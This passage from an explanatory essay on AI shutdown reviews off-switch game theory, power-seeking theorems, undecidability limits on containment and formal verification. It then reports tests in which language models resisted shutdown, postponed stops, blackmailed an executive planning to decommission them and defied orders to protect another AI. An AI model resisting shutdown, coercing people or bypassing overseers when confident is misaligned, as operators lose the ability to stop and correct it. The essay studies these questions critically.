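Waiting is never worse for the machine, and it is strictly better whenever the machine thinks u could be either positive or negative. The proof is the same as the one showing that free information can't hurt a rational decision maker, because the machine learns from the person's choice whether u is above or below zero. A lightning strike that switched the machine off would give it no information about u, so the machine would have reason to guard against it.

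Suppose the machine estimates that its action has a 0.95 chance of being worth +10 and a 0.05 chance of being worth −20. Acting at once has an expected value of 9.5 − 1 = 8.5. If the machine waits for a person who is always right, that person will stop the action if it would be harmful, so the expected value is 9.5. The machine therefore gains by waiting, even though it is 95 per cent sure that its action is good.

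The person may also make mistakes. If she chooses wrongly with probability e, she allows a good action with probability 1 − e and a bad one with probability e. Waiting then yields 9.5(1 − e) − 1e, or 9.5 − 10.5e. This exceeds the 8.5 from bypassing her only if e is below about 0.095, so a machine that estimates her error rate at more than about one in ten does better to bypass her. The table shows how the choice changes with the person's reliability and the machine's confidence.

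| Machine's belief about the action | Person's error rate | Acting at once | Waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% chance of harm | 0 | 8.5 | 9.5 |
| 5% chance of harm | 5% | 8.5 | 8.98 |
| 5% chance of harm | 20% | 8.5 | 7.4 |
| 1% chance of harm | 5% | 9.7 | 9.4 |
| No chance of harm | 5% | 10 | 9.5 |

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say that the result depends on people being fairly rational. They give the example of a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool, and think it would be irresponsible to show the toddler a big red off switch. The car is nearly certain of what it should do, and the toddler's decision to press the switch gives it almost no information.

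They work out the trade-off exactly for a machine whose beliefs about u follow a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ². The advantage of waiting over the better of the other two choices is

Δ = σ² E[π′] − |μ| Pr(C)

Here π is the probability that the person lets the action proceed, and π′ is how quickly this probability rises as the action gets better for her. C is the event that she overrules the machine's best guess. The first term is what the machine gains because her decision depends on how good the action is for her. It grows with the machine's uncertainty and with her ability to tell good actions from bad. The second term is what the machine would lose if she overruled it at random. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) later solved the game for any pattern of beliefs and any pattern of human error, and found that the machine's choice depends on only five statistics.

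Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find that the machine is most valuable when its uncertainty matches the evidence, so a designer shouldn't make it as uncertain as possible. Excess uncertainty gives the machine a stronger reason to wait but makes it worse at choosing what to propose, and this loss grows with the number of actions available.

The last two rows of the table show a more lasting difficulty. As the machine learns what the person wants, it gains less from asking her. With a 1 per cent chance of harm, it waits only if she errs less than about 2 per cent of the time. With no uncertainty, it should never wait for somebody who makes mistakes, because waiting yields a weighted average of the payoffs from acting and shutting down, which cannot exceed the larger of the two. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) derives the same result in a different version of the game.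 The machine is therefore least willing to accept shutdown when it is most confident, whether or not its confidence is justified.

### Objections to the game

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) examines unjustified confidence. CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is a general theory, and the off-switch game is a simple case of it. Carey describes scenarios in which programmers make an error in the set of goals they let the machine consider, which removes the machine's incentive to follow shutdown commands.

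In the numerical example, this can happen if the programmers forget that the action could do harm, so the machine gives u = −20 a probability of zero. The rule for updating probabilities multiplies the old probability by a factor that depends on the evidence, so a probability of zero stays at zero. The person may press the switch repeatedly, and the machine will only treat each press as another mistake. Her corrections therefore have no effect when they are most needed, which is when the machine has been built wrongly. Carey would prefer a machine that obeys shutdown commands even if its beliefs are wrong, as long as one small, verified module works. The circuit added to the Therac-25 protected patients in much the same way, because it did not depend on the rest of the program.

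The machine can also know something that the person does not. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024), Garber and colleagues show that a machine may then avoid shutdown even if the person is perfectly rational.

Suppose, for example, that a machine proposes to delete some old files. Only the machine can see whether there is a backup, and only the person knows whether a client still needs the files. Each possibility has a probability of one half. Deleting the files is worth 10, unless the client needs them and there is no backup, in which case it is worth −30. If the machine always asks, a person who knows that the client needs the files will refuse, because given what she knows, deleting them is worth −10 on average. Refusing is rational, but half the time there is a backup and she misses a gain of 10. The best plan for both is for the machine to delete the files without asking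 when it sees a backup, and to ask only when it doesn't.

The obvious remedy is for the machine to tell her about the backup. This works when the machine can pass on everything relevant in a form she can understand and check. It works less well when the machine has read ten thousand documents and she has read three. She also can't easily tell whether a machine bypassed her for a good reason or a bad one.

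Another objection is that the result depends on the rule by which the machine chooses. Sven Neth's *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (2025) disputes that the game gives any guarantee, and Thorstad cites it as a challenge to this whole approach. If the person is never wrong, waiting is at least as good whatever u turns out to be, so almost any sensible rule recommends it. The rule matters once she can be wrong. If her error rate is 5 per cent, a machine that maximises expected utility will wait, since waiting has an expected utility of 8.98 and acting has 8.5. But a machine that maximises its chance of getting the full 10 will act at once, because that gives it a 95 per cent chance, compared with about 90 per cent if it waits. A machine that considers only the worst case will switch itself off, since acting and waiting could both end in −20. Nobody has shown which rule, if any, a trained system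 follows.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge a further limit, which is that the machine in their game can learn about u only from the person's decision. If it had another way to find out, it might disable the switch, investigate and then decide. When the person is wrong 5 per cent of the time, waiting yields 8.98. If the machine could establish the truth itself, it would get 9.3 after subtracting 0.2 for the investigation.

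People's behaviour can also be an ambiguous guide to their goals. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) proves a limit on what a machine can infer from a person's action when that action suits more than one goal. Suppose that a woman who wants only tea will always reach for the tea, while a woman who is happy with either tea or coffee will do so half the time. If a machine starts out 90 per cent sure that a woman would take either and then sees her reach for the tea, it should raise its estimate that she wants only tea from 10 to about 18 per cent. It may well go on making coffee, even if she wants only tea and acted exactly as someone with that goal would. The paper's remedy is for people to choose actions that teach the machine what they want, and for machines to interpret those actions as teaching.

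*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) combines the two approaches by treating the shutdown problem as a special case of a game like Hadfield-Menell's and adding preferential gaps like Thornley's. Non-Archimedean utilities allow one consideration to outrank another so completely that no amount of the lesser can make up for a loss of the greater. If obeying a shutdown command has that rank, no opportunity can outweigh it, which would answer Thornley's worry that a dislike of tampering could be too weak.

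Soares and colleagues had already warned against giving absolute priority to preserving a machine's shutdown behaviour, because the machine might use valuable resources repeatedly checking that it could still shut down.

### What the models say about trained systems

In all of these models, the designer can write down the machine's goal. A language model gets whatever goals it has from training, so its developers can't set its compensation for shutdown or its degree of doubt about its instructions to the exact values the mathematics requires. They can only reward behaviour that looks right and hope that it carries over to new situations.

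In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023), Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar try to include training in the mathematics. They consider an agent that has learned some goal compatible with its training and then meets a new situation in which it can shut down. Any goal for which shutting down is best can be turned into another goal by swapping the value it gives to shutdown with the value it gives to some state that the agent can keep returning to. With the new goal, the agent will avoid shutdown if it cares enough about the future, because it can gain the value of the other state repeatedly. Every goal that favours shutdown therefore has at least one counterpart that opposes it, and more counterparts if there are more such states. If training is equally likely to produce any of these goals, the agent will probably avoid shutdown.

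Thorstad accepts the theorem but disputes the assumption that the goals are equally likely. He gives the example of a person who has learned not to steal and finds an unattended albino snake. She will leave it alone, even though she has never met that temptation before and can think of many other things to do with a snake. Trained models also generalise from what they have learned, and a model that wouldn't steal a garden snake is unlikely to steal an albino one. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) makes a similar objection to earlier theorems by Alexander Turner and colleagues, on the grounds that a count of possible goals is little help in predicting how an agent with one particular goal will behave.

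The criticism seems right about language models, whose training text includes a great deal about obedience and shutdown. It also includes a great deal about machines that refuse. In one set of tests that Thorstad discusses, some leading models kept working on a task after a warning that they would be shut down, and clearer instructions reduced or ended this.

That sensitivity to wording makes language models a poor fit for the theorems. Thornley's agents have stable preferences that don't depend on how someone describes the options, while a language model may stop or carry on depending on a sentence in its instructions. Such a model breaks his conditions, so his conclusions may not apply to it. This isn't reassuring, because an operator can't know beforehand which sentence will matter.

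These models may describe real agents better as agents improve. Developers increasingly reward agents for finishing long tasks, and an agent that plans well over many steps has to behave more like one with stable goals and some patience. Thornley derives his third theorem from those properties. Cullen and colleagues have also extended their training method from gridworlds to language models, so the mathematics can at least help researchers decide what to try.

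A mathematical model can also suggest what to test. The compensated machine shuts down once it observes that somebody has pressed the button, so it would pass a test that only involved pressing the button. Testers would need other tests to find its defects, such as breaking the button to see whether the machine reports it, or giving the machine a way to press its own button when a result is bad, as in the coin example.

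## Proofs about guaranteed control

Testing shows only how a machine behaved in the cases tried, however well those cases were chosen. Anyone who wants to know that it will always accept shutdown has to work this out beforehand from its design. Computer scientists have known since the 1930s that no method can predict the behaviour of every program, and some writers conclude that people can never guarantee their control of advanced AI. Other researchers are trying to build systems whose behaviour they can prove things about. The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because the lack of a method that works for every program does not rule out a proof about a particular one.

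### The halting problem

A program that prints the numbers from 1 to 10 soon stops, while a program that keeps returning to its first line runs forever. It is often, but not always, easy to tell whether a program will stop. Mathematicians have suspected for more than two centuries that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, as 10 is the sum of 3 and 7, but they have found neither a proof nor an exception. A short program could check 4, 6, 8 and so on, and stop at the first exception. Determining whether that program ever stops would settle the question.

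Running the program shows whether it will stop only if it does stop. If it is still running after a year, it might stop the next day or never.

The halting problem is to find one method that can correctly report, in a finite time, whether any given program will stop on any given input. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no such method exists, and the American logician Alonzo Church reached the same result independently. The proof shows that assuming a perfect halting checker exists leads to a contradiction.

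1. Write a new program, called Contrary, that takes the text of any program and uses the checker to find out whether that program stops when its input is its own text.
2. Make Contrary do the opposite. If the checker reports "stops", Contrary goes into an endless loop. If it reports "runs forever", Contrary stops.
3. Run Contrary on its own text. Whatever the checker reports about Contrary is now false, so the checker was not perfect.

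Computer scientists call a problem like this undecidable. A faster computer would not help, because the proof applies to computers of any speed. People can still predict what some particular programs will do. For example, they can tell that the program that counts to 10 will stop.

### A perfect checker for harm

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues applied this result to superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses people in almost every field, in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (2021). They imagine a checker that examines a program and its input and reports whether running the program would harm anyone. A controller then blocks the harmful programs and runs the rest.

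Suppose the harm checker is never wrong. Take the program that searches for an exception among the even numbers, and add a final instruction that opens the floodgates of a dam above a town. The search is only arithmetic and hurts nobody, so the combined program harms people exactly when the search finishes. To judge it correctly, the checker would have to determine whether the search finishes. Any other program could replace the search, so the harm checker would also be a perfect halting checker, which cannot exist.

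Alfonseca and colleagues then move from programs in general to a superintelligent machine. They assume that such a machine could run any program and could take at least one harmful action. Checking the machine would then be as hard as checking all programs, so they conclude that no algorithm can decide when to contain it.

The argument is one case of a theorem that Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953. Rice proved that if some programs behave in a certain way and others don't, no method can tell for every program whether it behaves that way. Alfonseca and colleagues state the theorem for any property that some programs have and others lack. This is slightly too broad, because it includes a program's number of lines, which anyone can count. But the theorem does apply to shutdown. If the last instruction makes the program ignore stop commands instead of opening the floodgates, the same reasoning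 shows that no checker can tell for every program whether it will keep accepting stop commands.

### What the theorem leaves open

The Max Planck Society, where two of the researchers worked, announced the result under the headline *We wouldn't be able to control superintelligent machines*. The theorem does not show this, because it limits prediction, which is only one part of control. A person who cannot tell whether the search will ever finish can still unplug the computer. Of the four parts of the premise, the theorem counts against foreseeability, but it does not establish whether a stop command will work or whether a machine will resist it. Prediction still matters a great deal when nobody can reverse the harm, as with the floodgates.

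Also, the theorem rules out only a checker that is right about every program. A checker that rejects everything will never let a harmful program through. A more useful one would accept a program only after finding a proof that it is harmless, and would reject everything else, including some harmless programs. In an earlier draft, *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016), Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues called containment impossible in principle. In the published version, they limit the claim to "total containment" and add that in the best case people must accept a tiny but positive error rate. Even that is a little too pessimistic, since all the errors could be rejections of harmless programs.

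*Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge University, makes the most important objection, which is that engineers are interested in particular programs, not arbitrary ones. Similarly, no procedure can prove or disprove every mathematical statement, but mathematicians can prove particular ones, such as Pythagoras's theorem.

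Alfonseca and colleagues had already accepted that engineers can verify restricted kinds of program, such as those for scheduling trains, but they think the restrictions would make a superintelligence useless. They argue that it would need a programming language that can express any program, and that it would have to take in the state of the whole world to deal with problems such as epidemics and climate change. The argument about language is weak, since a program that counts to 10 is no harder to analyse in a powerful language than in a limited one. CSER adds that designers could build an AI that does not run arbitrary programs. People with pencil and paper could also carry out any program in principle, but they have reasons for what they choose to calculate. The argument about taking in the state of the world is stronger, and it remains a problem for anyone who wants to prove that an AI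 is safe.

Alfonseca and colleagues use the "busy beaver" puzzle to suggest how hard it can be to analyze even very simple machines. The puzzle is to find, for a given number of internal states, the machine that writes the most symbols before stopping. When they wrote, mathematicians had solved it only for machines with up to four states, and about 40 five-state machines had resisted analysis. In 2024 an online collaboration, the Busy Beaver Challenge, settled the five-state case with a computer-checked proof. This shows that people can solve particular cases even though the general problem is undecidable. It offers little reassurance about large systems, though, since the six-state record holder that Alfonseca and colleagues cite runs for more than 10³⁶⁵³⁴ steps.

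### Programs that have to stop

A program that must stop after a fixed number of steps doesn't need a halting checker. A language model does a fixed amount of arithmetic to produce each piece of text, so *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) points out that people could in principle check such a network on every possible input. There are far too many inputs to do this in practice. An input of 300 bits, less than 40 characters of ordinary text, can take about 2 × 10⁹⁰ forms, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

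The halting problem returns when a model runs as an agent, because the surrounding program runs the model repeatedly with no fixed end. Melo and colleagues propose a counter that ends the run after a set number of steps. This guarantees a limited form of shutdown even if nobody notices that anything is wrong, but it doesn't stop a program the agent has started on another computer.

Melo and colleagues also propose a filter. A second program, the judge, checks each output before it takes effect and replaces any unacceptable output with a harmless one. The whole system then meets the judge's standard by construction, whatever the model produces. They acknowledge that the main difficulty is writing the judge. For an agent, the judge would also have to check sequences of actions, because small payments that are each acceptable could together empty an account.

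### Yampolskiy's case against full control

In *On Controllability of AI* (2020), Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, argues more broadly that people cannot fully control advanced AI. He begins with the burden of proof. Computer scientists normally check that a problem is solvable before investing in solving it, and he found no proof that the problem of controlling AI is solvable.

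He distinguishes four kinds of control by how a self-driving car might respond to a passenger who says "Please stop the car!"

- Explicit control: the car stops at once, even in the middle of a motorway.
- Implicit control: the car stops at the first safe place, such as the hard shoulder.
- Aligned control: the car infers that the passenger probably wants a toilet and drives to the next rest stop.
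- Delegated control: the car does not wait for a command, and stops at a gym because the passenger would benefit from exercise.

Each step down this list shifts more decisions from the passenger to the machine. Yampolskiy argues that explicit control is unsafe because the machine will carry out mistaken and malicious orders, and that under delegated control people are no longer in charge. He concludes that "neither option provides control and safety".

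The examples don't quite support him. A car that pulls over to the hard shoulder gives its passenger a fair amount of both, and he rejects such compromises only because he thinks partial safety is worthless when human survival is at stake. His point about malicious orders is true, but it shows that a controllable machine can be dangerous, not that people cannot control it.

Yampolskiy chooses to consider the hardest case, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself. He accepts that people can verify and fully control a program that plays noughts and crosses. He defends his focus on the hardest case by comparing it with cryptography, where experts also plan for the worst. But a cryptographer plans for the worst attack on a cipher she has chosen, so it doesn't matter to her that most possible ciphers are easy to break. Similarly, a designer needs only one controllable system and doesn't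 have to prove that all systems are controllable.

Yampolskiy quotes this objection himself. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had studied utility indifference, wrote that a claim of impossibility covers every design anyone will ever think of, so a single counterexample would refute it. Another writer, Baumann, argued that people can design artificial agents however they like and need only one approach that works.

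These replies show that Yampolskiy has not proved his thesis, but they don't supply a provably safe design. Companies also choose designs mainly for what they can do, and nobody chose language models because they were easy to analyse. Yampolskiy also quotes the argument that even if somebody found such a design, someone else could remove the protections from a copy and distribute it widely. A proof about the original program wouldn't cover the altered copy, so preventing this would take laws or secrecy as well as mathematics.

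### A probability and a reason to believe it

If absolute certainty is too much to ask, a guarantee needs another standard. *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) defines a guarantee as a numerical probability that something will happen, together with "a reason to believe that number". Anthony Aguirre, a physicist, opposes building superintelligence and would allow autonomous systems only with guarantees that limit what they can do. Industries such as aviation already publish such figures in safety cases, which argue from evidence rather than proof.

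Both halves of the definition matter. The makers of the Therac-25 had precise figures for its safety but no good reason to believe them. Baumann gave a probability of about 80 per cent that advanced AI would share its operators' goals, at least in a narrow sense. His reasons were informal, and nobody could check the figure.

When the acceptable risk is fairly high, testing can provide an estimate of the risk and a reason to believe it. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) give the example of a car that drives a million miles without needing its test driver. They infer that its failure rate is probably below one in a million miles. The confidence in that inference is only about 63 per cent, and reaching 95 per cent would take three million miles. The inference also assumes that conditions stay the same, but other drivers may become more aggressive once they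 are used to such cars. An AI system might also recognise a test and behave differently in it. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months before release, but users got round its safety measures within a day.

Dalrymple and colleagues therefore want guarantees that rest on a mathematical model. They combine three components, which an automatic insulin pump can illustrate.

- A safety specification defines what is acceptable, for example that the chance of a patient's blood sugar falling below a certain level must be less than one in a million per year.
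- A world model describes how insulin, food and exercise affect blood sugar.
- A verifier produces a proof, which other people can check, that the pump meets the specification if the world model is right.

The guarantee depends heavily on the accuracy of the world model. Alcohol can lower blood sugar, and if the model for an insulin pump leaves this out, the proof will still be valid but a patient who drinks may collapse. Dalrymple and colleagues ask for a world model that covers every effect relevant to the specification and overestimates the danger where it is uncertain. That is a reasonable demand for a pump, but for an agent with internet access, the model would also have to cover how strangers respond to its messages.

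Some specifications are also much harder to write than others. "The pump never delivers more than ten units in an hour" mentions only the pump, but "the pump never harms anyone" requires definitions of harm and of causing it, which Dalrymple and colleagues admit are not easy to formalise. If a patient trusts the pump and skips a meal, it is not obvious who or what caused any resulting harm. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest using several specifications at once, so that a mistake in one matters less.

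An engineer could have written a precise rule linking the Therac-25's strong beam to the position of its turntable, and trying to prove that the program obeyed it could have exposed both faults. A proof that MCAS met Boeing's requirements might well have succeeded, however, because the requirements themselves allowed MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly in response to one bad sensor.

### What engineers have proved

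Formal verification means proving that a program meets a precise specification. The best-known success is seL4, a microkernel, which is the small core of an operating system that controls other programs' access to memory and hardware. Nora Ammann, in *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), reports that verified components such as seL4 withstood sustained attacks by expert testers on real systems, including a helicopter with people on board. The tests were part of HACMS, a programme of the American defence research agency DARPA.

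This is strong evidence that proofs can hold on real machines, but the verified parts of those machines were small. The original seL4 kernel had about 8,700 lines of code, and the effort of proof has historically grown much faster than the size of the system. Ammann notes that a language model has already rewritten a 16,000-line scientific toolkit by itself, a job that might take people between two and 17 weeks. Developers can therefore produce software far faster than anyone can verify it.

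Language models are even harder to verify. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) describes formal verification as giving a 100 per cent guarantee under specified assumptions, but finds that current methods cannot give strong assurances about how the most advanced AI systems will behave. This is partly because nobody has a precise specification for most of what such a system does. Even with a specification, the calculation needed for a proof may be too large. Ammann thinks it may be impractical to find a conventional proof that a neural network will keep a power grid stable.

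Ammann hopes to get round this with certificates, which are hard to find but easy to check. For example, if a ball in a bowl loses energy whenever it moves, it must eventually settle, and nobody has to calculate its exact path to know this. For a power grid, an AI could search for a quantity that behaves the same way, and a small, trusted program could then check it. People would not need to trust the AI that found the certificate, because a wrong one would fail the check. They would still have to decide whether the specification and the assumptions were right, and Ammann expects human attention to shift to these.

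Ammann directs the £59 million Safeguarded AI programme at ARIA, a British government agency that funds ambitious research. In 2024 the programme set out to show that advanced AI could do useful work under mathematical guarantees, and thereby build agreement that powerful AI should operate only through verified "gatekeepers". By May 2026 it had shifted its focus to verification tools and cybersecurity, because AI had advanced faster than expected and timely international agreement looked less likely. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page lists eight new projects, worth £22 million in total, to test whether AI can help prove that widely used software and hardware are secure. Their subjects include the containment of AI agents.

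Containment may be the most promising use of proof for keeping AI under control, because it doesn't require a proof about the AI itself. Aguirre wants researchers to be able to prove that a system has a working off switch, and says this is already possible for short programs and simple properties. A verified kernel could guarantee that an agent can reach only the files and connections its operators have allowed, and that their stop command ends it. The guarantee would hold however unpredictable the agent was, provided the hardware worked and the operators had set the permissions correctly. It would not cover how the agent used its access. An agent allowed to send email could still try to persuade someone outside to do what the kernel prevented it from doing.

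## Shutdown tests on language models

Nobody can yet prove how a language model will respond to an order to shut down, so researchers test this by giving the order. Palisade Research, an independent AI safety organisation, published the best-known tests in 2025. Several leading models interfered with their own shutdown and carried on with simple maths problems. Researchers have since tested newer models in other ways, but people still disagree about why the older ones interfered.

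### Palisade's experiments

Palisade put each model in a sandbox and asked it to solve a short series of maths problems, which it had to request one at a time. After a few problems, a message warned that the computer would shut down when the model requested the next one. A model complied if it let the shutdown happen and left the task unfinished, and resisted if it interfered with the shutdown and went on to the remaining problems.

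In one set of 100 runs, OpenAI's o3 resisted shutdown 79 times, according to News Ghana's *Advanced AI Systems Display Self Preservation Tendencies*. *The Law of Stop* (2026), a paper on the governance of AI agents, puts the eventual total at more than 100,000 trials on thirteen models. Thorstad reports that the three most capable models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, resisted in 88 to 95 per cent of runs. He finds this unsurprising because Palisade had told them to complete a task and given them no reason to think shutdown would do anything but interrupt it.

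Palisade then told the models to allow the shutdown. Resistance fell to zero in GPT-5 and 2 per cent in o3, but the instruction had much less effect on Grok 4. The table combines figures for Grok 4 from Thorstad and News Ghana.

| Instruction to Grok 4 | Runs in which it resisted |
|---|---|
| Nothing about allowing shutdown | 93% |
| Allow shutdown | 72% |
| Allow shutdown even if it interferes with the task | 67% |
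| Allowing shutdown takes priority over any other instruction | 2% |
| Allow shutdown, placed in the system prompt | 97% |

The system prompt contains standing instructions that a developer gives a model before the user's first message. It is supposed to carry more authority than the user's messages, so an operator would naturally put a rule about shutdown there, but in Palisade's tests that made the rule less effective. Resistance rose from 93 to 97 per cent, and the other figures suggest that the placement was responsible, since the strictest wording nearly eliminated resistance elsewhere. Live Science's *AI models refuse to shut themselves down when prompted* attributes the rise to stricter wording.

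Thorstad points out that the problem was largely with one of the thirteen models, Grok 4, and that most of the results for the other twelve could count as evidence against widespread resistance. This is fair, but the other models' behaviour would be little reassurance to an operator using Grok 4.

### Were the instructions unclear?

Researchers at Google DeepMind suspected that the models' instructions didn't make clear which order took priority, since a model can't both solve every problem and allow a shutdown halfway through. In *Self preservation or instruction ambiguity*, they rebuilt the test and ran Gemini 2.5 Pro through it 1,000 times under each set of instructions.

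The researchers counted a run as compliant only if the model requested the next problem immediately after the warning. In the original set-up it did so 7 per cent of the time. Many of the other runs were fairly innocent, because trying to hand in answers early also counted as a failure. When the researchers told the model beforehand that it might receive a shutdown message and must comply, compliance rose to 84 per cent. When they added that allowing shutdown took priority over all other instructions, it rose to 100 per cent.

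The last version also told the model to keep requesting problems after the warning. In earlier runs, the model had sometimes done nothing, apparently as a way of accepting shutdown, and the test had counted this as non-compliance.

The researchers then told the model that its operators would wipe it and replace it with a newer one, which should have provoked any instinct for survival. It still complied every time. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also never tried to avoid shutdown under either set of clarified instructions, in 500 runs each. All three models complied every time when the shutdown order came after they had finished the task.

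Many models write out their reasoning before they act, which offers another clue to why some runs did not comply. In a third of the non-compliant runs in the original set-up, Gemini's written reasoning included the possibility that the shutdown message was part of the real challenge. Fewer runs failed after the advance warning, but the share that included this possibility rose to 89 per cent. One of the researchers compared the test to an escape room in which a voice announces that the game will end early if the player takes the key. Most players would assume the announcement was part of the puzzle.

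A commenter on the analysis thought the instructions were already clear, since someone told before a maths quiz to give up their pen if anyone comes to take it wouldn't hide the pen. This is a good objection to calling the behaviour a simple misunderstanding. But unlike the escape-room comparison, it doesn't explain why a sentence about priority made so much difference.

A small independent replication supports the DeepMind result. BlueDot's *Shutdown resistance revisited* describes a one-week project that ran Palisade's published code on o4-mini, with the instruction to allow shutdown in the system prompt. The model resisted in about 15 of 100 runs, compared with 23.4 per cent of Palisade's 1,000 runs. With wording modelled on DeepMind's, it resisted in none of 100 runs.

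### Finishing the task or staying alive

Palisade accepted that wording mattered but argued that ambiguity "can't be the whole explanation", Live Science reports. Some models had still resisted when Palisade gave them instructions it considered unambiguous. The DeepMind researchers tested Palisade's clarified instructions in their own version of the experiment and found them less effective than the ones they had written themselves. The two groups agreed that some clear-looking instructions fail, but disagreed about whether the models or the wording caused the remaining failures.

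Palisade thought the most likely cause was reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for getting results. If developers reward a model mainly for finishing tasks, it may learn to put finishing them ahead of carefully following instructions. Palisade said this needed further work.

DeepMind's finding that models complied once they had finished the task fits the explanation that they have learned to finish tasks. But unclear instructions would produce the same result, since a finished task no longer conflicts with an order to stop. The two explanations could both be true, because a model that has learned to finish tasks will tend to interpret unclear instructions in favour of finishing.

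The language model would then be resisting shutdown without having a will of its own, which the mathematical models of shutdown also predict. A critic commenting on the DeepMind analysis argued that an explicit instruction may outweigh a model's reason for staying on without removing that reason, and that nobody can write an instruction for every harmful thing a model might find useful. The researchers replied that a model whose goals people can set and limit in ordinary language is much less dangerous than one with lasting goals of its own, but they agreed that their wording was not a general solution.

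The evidence for a drive to survive is weaker. TRT World's *Advanced AI models show “survival-like” behaviours, researchers warn* (2025) reports that the models Palisade tested resisted more often when told they would never run again. A similar threat had no effect in DeepMind's tests, but those models also had clear instructions about what took priority. The threat might matter only when the instructions are unclear.

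Anthropic's experiments provide better evidence for the survival explanation. Anthropic placed leading models in a simulated company that planned to decommission them, and they blackmailed the responsible executive in 79 to 96 per cent of runs, according to *The Law of Stop*. Most of the models still did so in a version that gave them no explicit goal and said that the replacement had the same goals. A desire to finish a task can't easily explain that. Anthropic thought the cause might be a mixture of a desire for self-preservation, faulty reasoning about the company's interests and suspicion of the set-up.

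Psychologist Peter J. Marshall is sceptical of comparing AI models that resist shutdown with living things. In Digi24's *De ce refuză unele modele de inteligență artificială să fie oprite*, he points to a robot vacuum cleaner that returns to its charger when its battery runs low. It does this because its designers built it to, and nobody concludes that it wants to live. A rabbit that escapes a fox, by contrast, is constantly rebuilding its own body, so continuing to exist means something different for a rabbit than for a program. His argument is a reason not to infer a survival instinct from a model's resistance to shutdown.

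A study from April 2026 doesn't fit neatly with any of the three explanations. Researchers at Berkeley and Santa Cruz gave seven models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, instructions that would shut down another AI. Toback (2026), in *I'm Sorry Hal, I Can't Say That*, reports that models defied the instructions in order to protect the other system, not themselves. In at least one scenario, the shutdown was a consequence of the task itself.

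### Results from 2026

The largest newer test found much lower rates. In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) inserted a shutdown request into recordings of agents working on software and asked a model to respond. They used 50 cases from each of three collections: SWE-bench Verified (repairs to real programs), Terminal-Bench 2 (jobs done by typed commands) and SWE-chat (developers working with coding agents). With seven models, six kinds of request and ten positions in each recording, they ran 63,000 evaluations.

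The models could check a digital signature to confirm that a request came from their operator. Biyani and colleagues counted a response as non-compliant if the model postponed the shutdown, refused it or kept working. Overall, 0.8 per cent of responses were non-compliant on SWE-bench, 3.6 per cent on Terminal-Bench and 1.4 per cent on SWE-chat.

These figures don't show that models have improved since 2025, because the test is different. Here the models had no shutdown mechanism to interfere with, and a single attempt to finish a job counted against them. In 18.5 per cent of the failures on SWE-chat, the model hardly resisted, agreeing to stop but choosing the option to postpone.

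The signature made a large difference. The table shows the results on Terminal-Bench and on a separate test in which the researchers planted a false shutdown request in a file or database that the model had to read.

| Model | Non-compliant, signature available | Non-compliant, no signature | Stopped for a false request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
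| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

When requests carried no signature, the models that were best at obeying real ones tended to be the easiest to stop with false ones. An agent that can't tell who sent a request risks either obeying strangers or ignoring its operator. Fable 5's 23 per cent therefore looks less like defiance than it would in a test without false requests. Adding a way to identify the operator lets a model obey real requests and reject false ones.

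On SWE-chat, 60.8 per cent of non-compliant responses came after the model had checked the signature on the shutdown request and received confirmation that it was genuine. Kimi K3 confirmed one request and then postponed the shutdown because it had finished a repair but not submitted it. In another case, a message told it to stop at once because it had used 95 per cent of its budget. It treated this as a reason to hurry, and wrote that it needed to apply the fix before the budget ran out.

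Models often gave unfinished work as a reason for continuing, as in 2025. In about a quarter of the non-compliant responses on SWE-chat, the model prioritised the task, and in another 8 per cent it said the task was nearly finished. A model's stated reason may not be the real cause of its behaviour, but these responses are at least consistent with Palisade's account of training.

### What the tests can establish

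A test like Palisade's can show that a model is capable of interfering with its shutdown, which disproves any claim that models never do so. It doesn't measure how often this happens in ordinary use. *The Law of Stop* likewise describes such behaviour as possible but not shown to be common.

Critics have also complained that the settings are artificial. The Week's *AI models may be developing a ‘survival drive’* quotes Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, who replied that companies generally don't want their models misbehaving "even in contrived scenarios". He is right that a contrived failure can expose a real weakness. But nobody knows how a model's behaviour in a maths quiz with a shutdown warning relates to its behaviour in real use, whereas engineers know roughly how a crash test relates to a crash on the road.

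A model may also behave differently because it recognises a test, and it is hard to predict which way this will skew the results. Gemini seems to have resisted more because it suspected a puzzle, but another model might behave better if it suspects it is being tested. Biyani and colleagues asked two other models to estimate how likely each transcript was to come from a test. The SWE-chat cases averaged 0.79, about the same as transcripts of real use, whereas the other two collections averaged about 0.95 or more. Realistic recordings therefore help make a test less obvious, although the scores don't show whether the tested models themselves recognised one.

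The test also does not cover other kinds of resistance. Biyani and colleagues acknowledge that a model that persuaded its operator never to order a shutdown would score perfectly. They tested only software work and goals that the model received during the task, not goals it might have acquired in training. They also recorded the model's decision to stop without checking that any running process had ended. Operators can check this only through drills on the systems they use.

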